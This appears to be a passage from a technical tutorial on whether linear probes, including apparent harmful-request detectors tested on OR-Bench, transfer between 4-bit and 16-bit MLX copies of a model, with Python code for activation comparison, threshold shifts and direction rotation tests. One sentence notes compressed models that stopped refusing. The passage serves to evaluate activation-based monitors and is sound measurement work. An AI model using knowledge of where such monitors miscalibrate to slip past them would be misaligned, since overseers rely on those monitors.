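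The threshold transferred less well than the ranking. On OR-Bench, a second dataset, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the requests that sound harmful but aren't, and 38% to 68% when applied to the distilled models. AUROC on the same dataset changed by no more than 0.042 in either direction. The scores probably rose for safe and unsafe prompts alike, a shift that AUROC doesn't measure.

### Evidence from MLX

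None of these studies ran its models in MLX. The simulated quantization in Varshney's study comes closest to MLX's method, but the study covers only one model.

PyPI's page for mlx-lens compares the best steering strengths on a Mac with those on NVIDIA hardware, and gives a correlation of 0.88 and an average ratio of 1.01. An average ratio near 1 rules out a large overall difference, but single vectors could still differ, since ratios of 0.80 and 1.22 also average 1.01. The page doesn't give the underlying data or the number of vectors. The figures are for steering, so they don't show whether a probe trained on one platform would give the same results on the other.

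### A check on 4-bit and 16-bit copies

A Mac owner can fill part of this gap with a small experiment. Both copies should come from the same original weights, and converting them oneself is the surest way to achieve this:

```python
from mlx_lm import convert

repo = "meta-llama/Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct"
convert(repo, mlx_path="llama-16bit")
convert(repo, mlx_path="llama-4bit", quantize=True,
        q_bits=4, q_group_size=64)
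```

Ready-made quantized copies can differ from the original model in more than precision. The examples for mlx-lens use a 4-bit Gemma model with "qat" in its name, short for quantization-aware training. In this method, the developer trains the model further so that rounding affects it less. Comparing this model with the ordinary 16-bit Gemma would mix the effects of quantization with those of the extra training.

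The next step is to record activations from both copies with the same token IDs, layer, readout position and batch size. In the code below, `X4` and `X16` hold these activations, with one row per example. `train` and `test` come from a grouped split, and `pipe` is the standardised logistic regression from the earlier code.

```python
probe = pipe.fit(X4[train], y[train])
s4 = probe.decision_function(X4[test])
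s16 = probe.decision_function(X16[test])

print("AUROC:", roc_auc_score(y[test], s4),
      roc_auc_score(y[test], s16))
print("changed verdicts:", np.mean((s4 > 0) != (s16 > 0)))
slope, intercept = np.polyfit(s4, s16, 1)
print("line:", slope, intercept,
      "R2:", np.corrcoef(s4, s16)[0, 1] ** 2)
```

The intercept estimates how far a score near the threshold moves. Training and testing a second probe on `X16` shows how well a probe fitted to the 16-bit copy can decode the concept.

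| Result on the 16-bit copy | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Similar AUROC, few changed verdicts | The probe carries over | Report both scores |
| Similar AUROC, many verdicts changed in one direction | The scores have shifted | Set a new threshold on labelled training examples |
| Lower AUROC, but the new probe does well | The direction has moved | Use the new probe |
| Lower AUROC for both probes | The concept is harder to decode in this copy | Limit the claim to the 4-bit copy |

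The researcher needs to define "similar" before the test, for example as a difference in AUROC of less than 0.02. The cluster bootstrap can give an interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies between −0.02 and 0.02, the researcher can say that the scores agree to within that margin. An interval from −0.06 to 0.04 includes zero but also losses that would matter, so the test set is too small to settle the question. Recording the 4-bit copy twice with different batch sizes also helps, because the share of verdicts that change between the two runs shows how much of the difference ordinary rounding could explain.

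To compare directions as well, the researcher can add the split-half test. A few coordinates with very large values can dominate a cosine, so the code first divides both sets of activations by the same standard deviations:

```python
sd = X16[train].std(axis=0)
Z4, Z16, t = X4[train] / sd, X16[train] / sd, y[train]

def direction(Z, t):
    v = Z[t == 1].mean(axis=0) - Z[t == 0].mean(axis=0)
    return v / np.linalg.norm(v)

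rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
null = []
for _ in range(200):
    half = np.zeros(len(t), dtype=bool)
    for c in (0, 1):
        i = rng.permutation(np.flatnonzero(t == c))
        half[i[:len(i) // 2]] = True
    null.append(direction(Z4[half], t[half])
                @ direction(Z4[~half], t[~half]))

print(direction(Z4, t) @ direction(Z16, t),
      np.mean(null), np.std(null))
```

A cosine more than two standard deviations below the average of `null` suggests a rotation. This version of the code splits the data by individual example. For data with matched pairs or variants of one story, it should keep each pair or set of variants in the same half.

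To claim that the model uses the concept, the researcher also has to run the intervention on both copies. For grammatical number, the researcher would compute the direction separately in each copy, erase it, and compare the change in M, the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". This step is needed even if the probe carries over perfectly, as the compressed models that stopped refusing suggest.

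When the 16-bit copy doesn't fit into memory, an 8-bit copy is the next best reference. With groups of 64, it takes 8.5 bits per weight, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 9 GB. If the 4-bit and 8-bit copies give the same result, that result is more likely to hold at 16 bits, but it could still differ. Testing a smaller model from the same family at both 4 and 16 bits would show whether the procedure works, though not whether the larger model behaves the same way.
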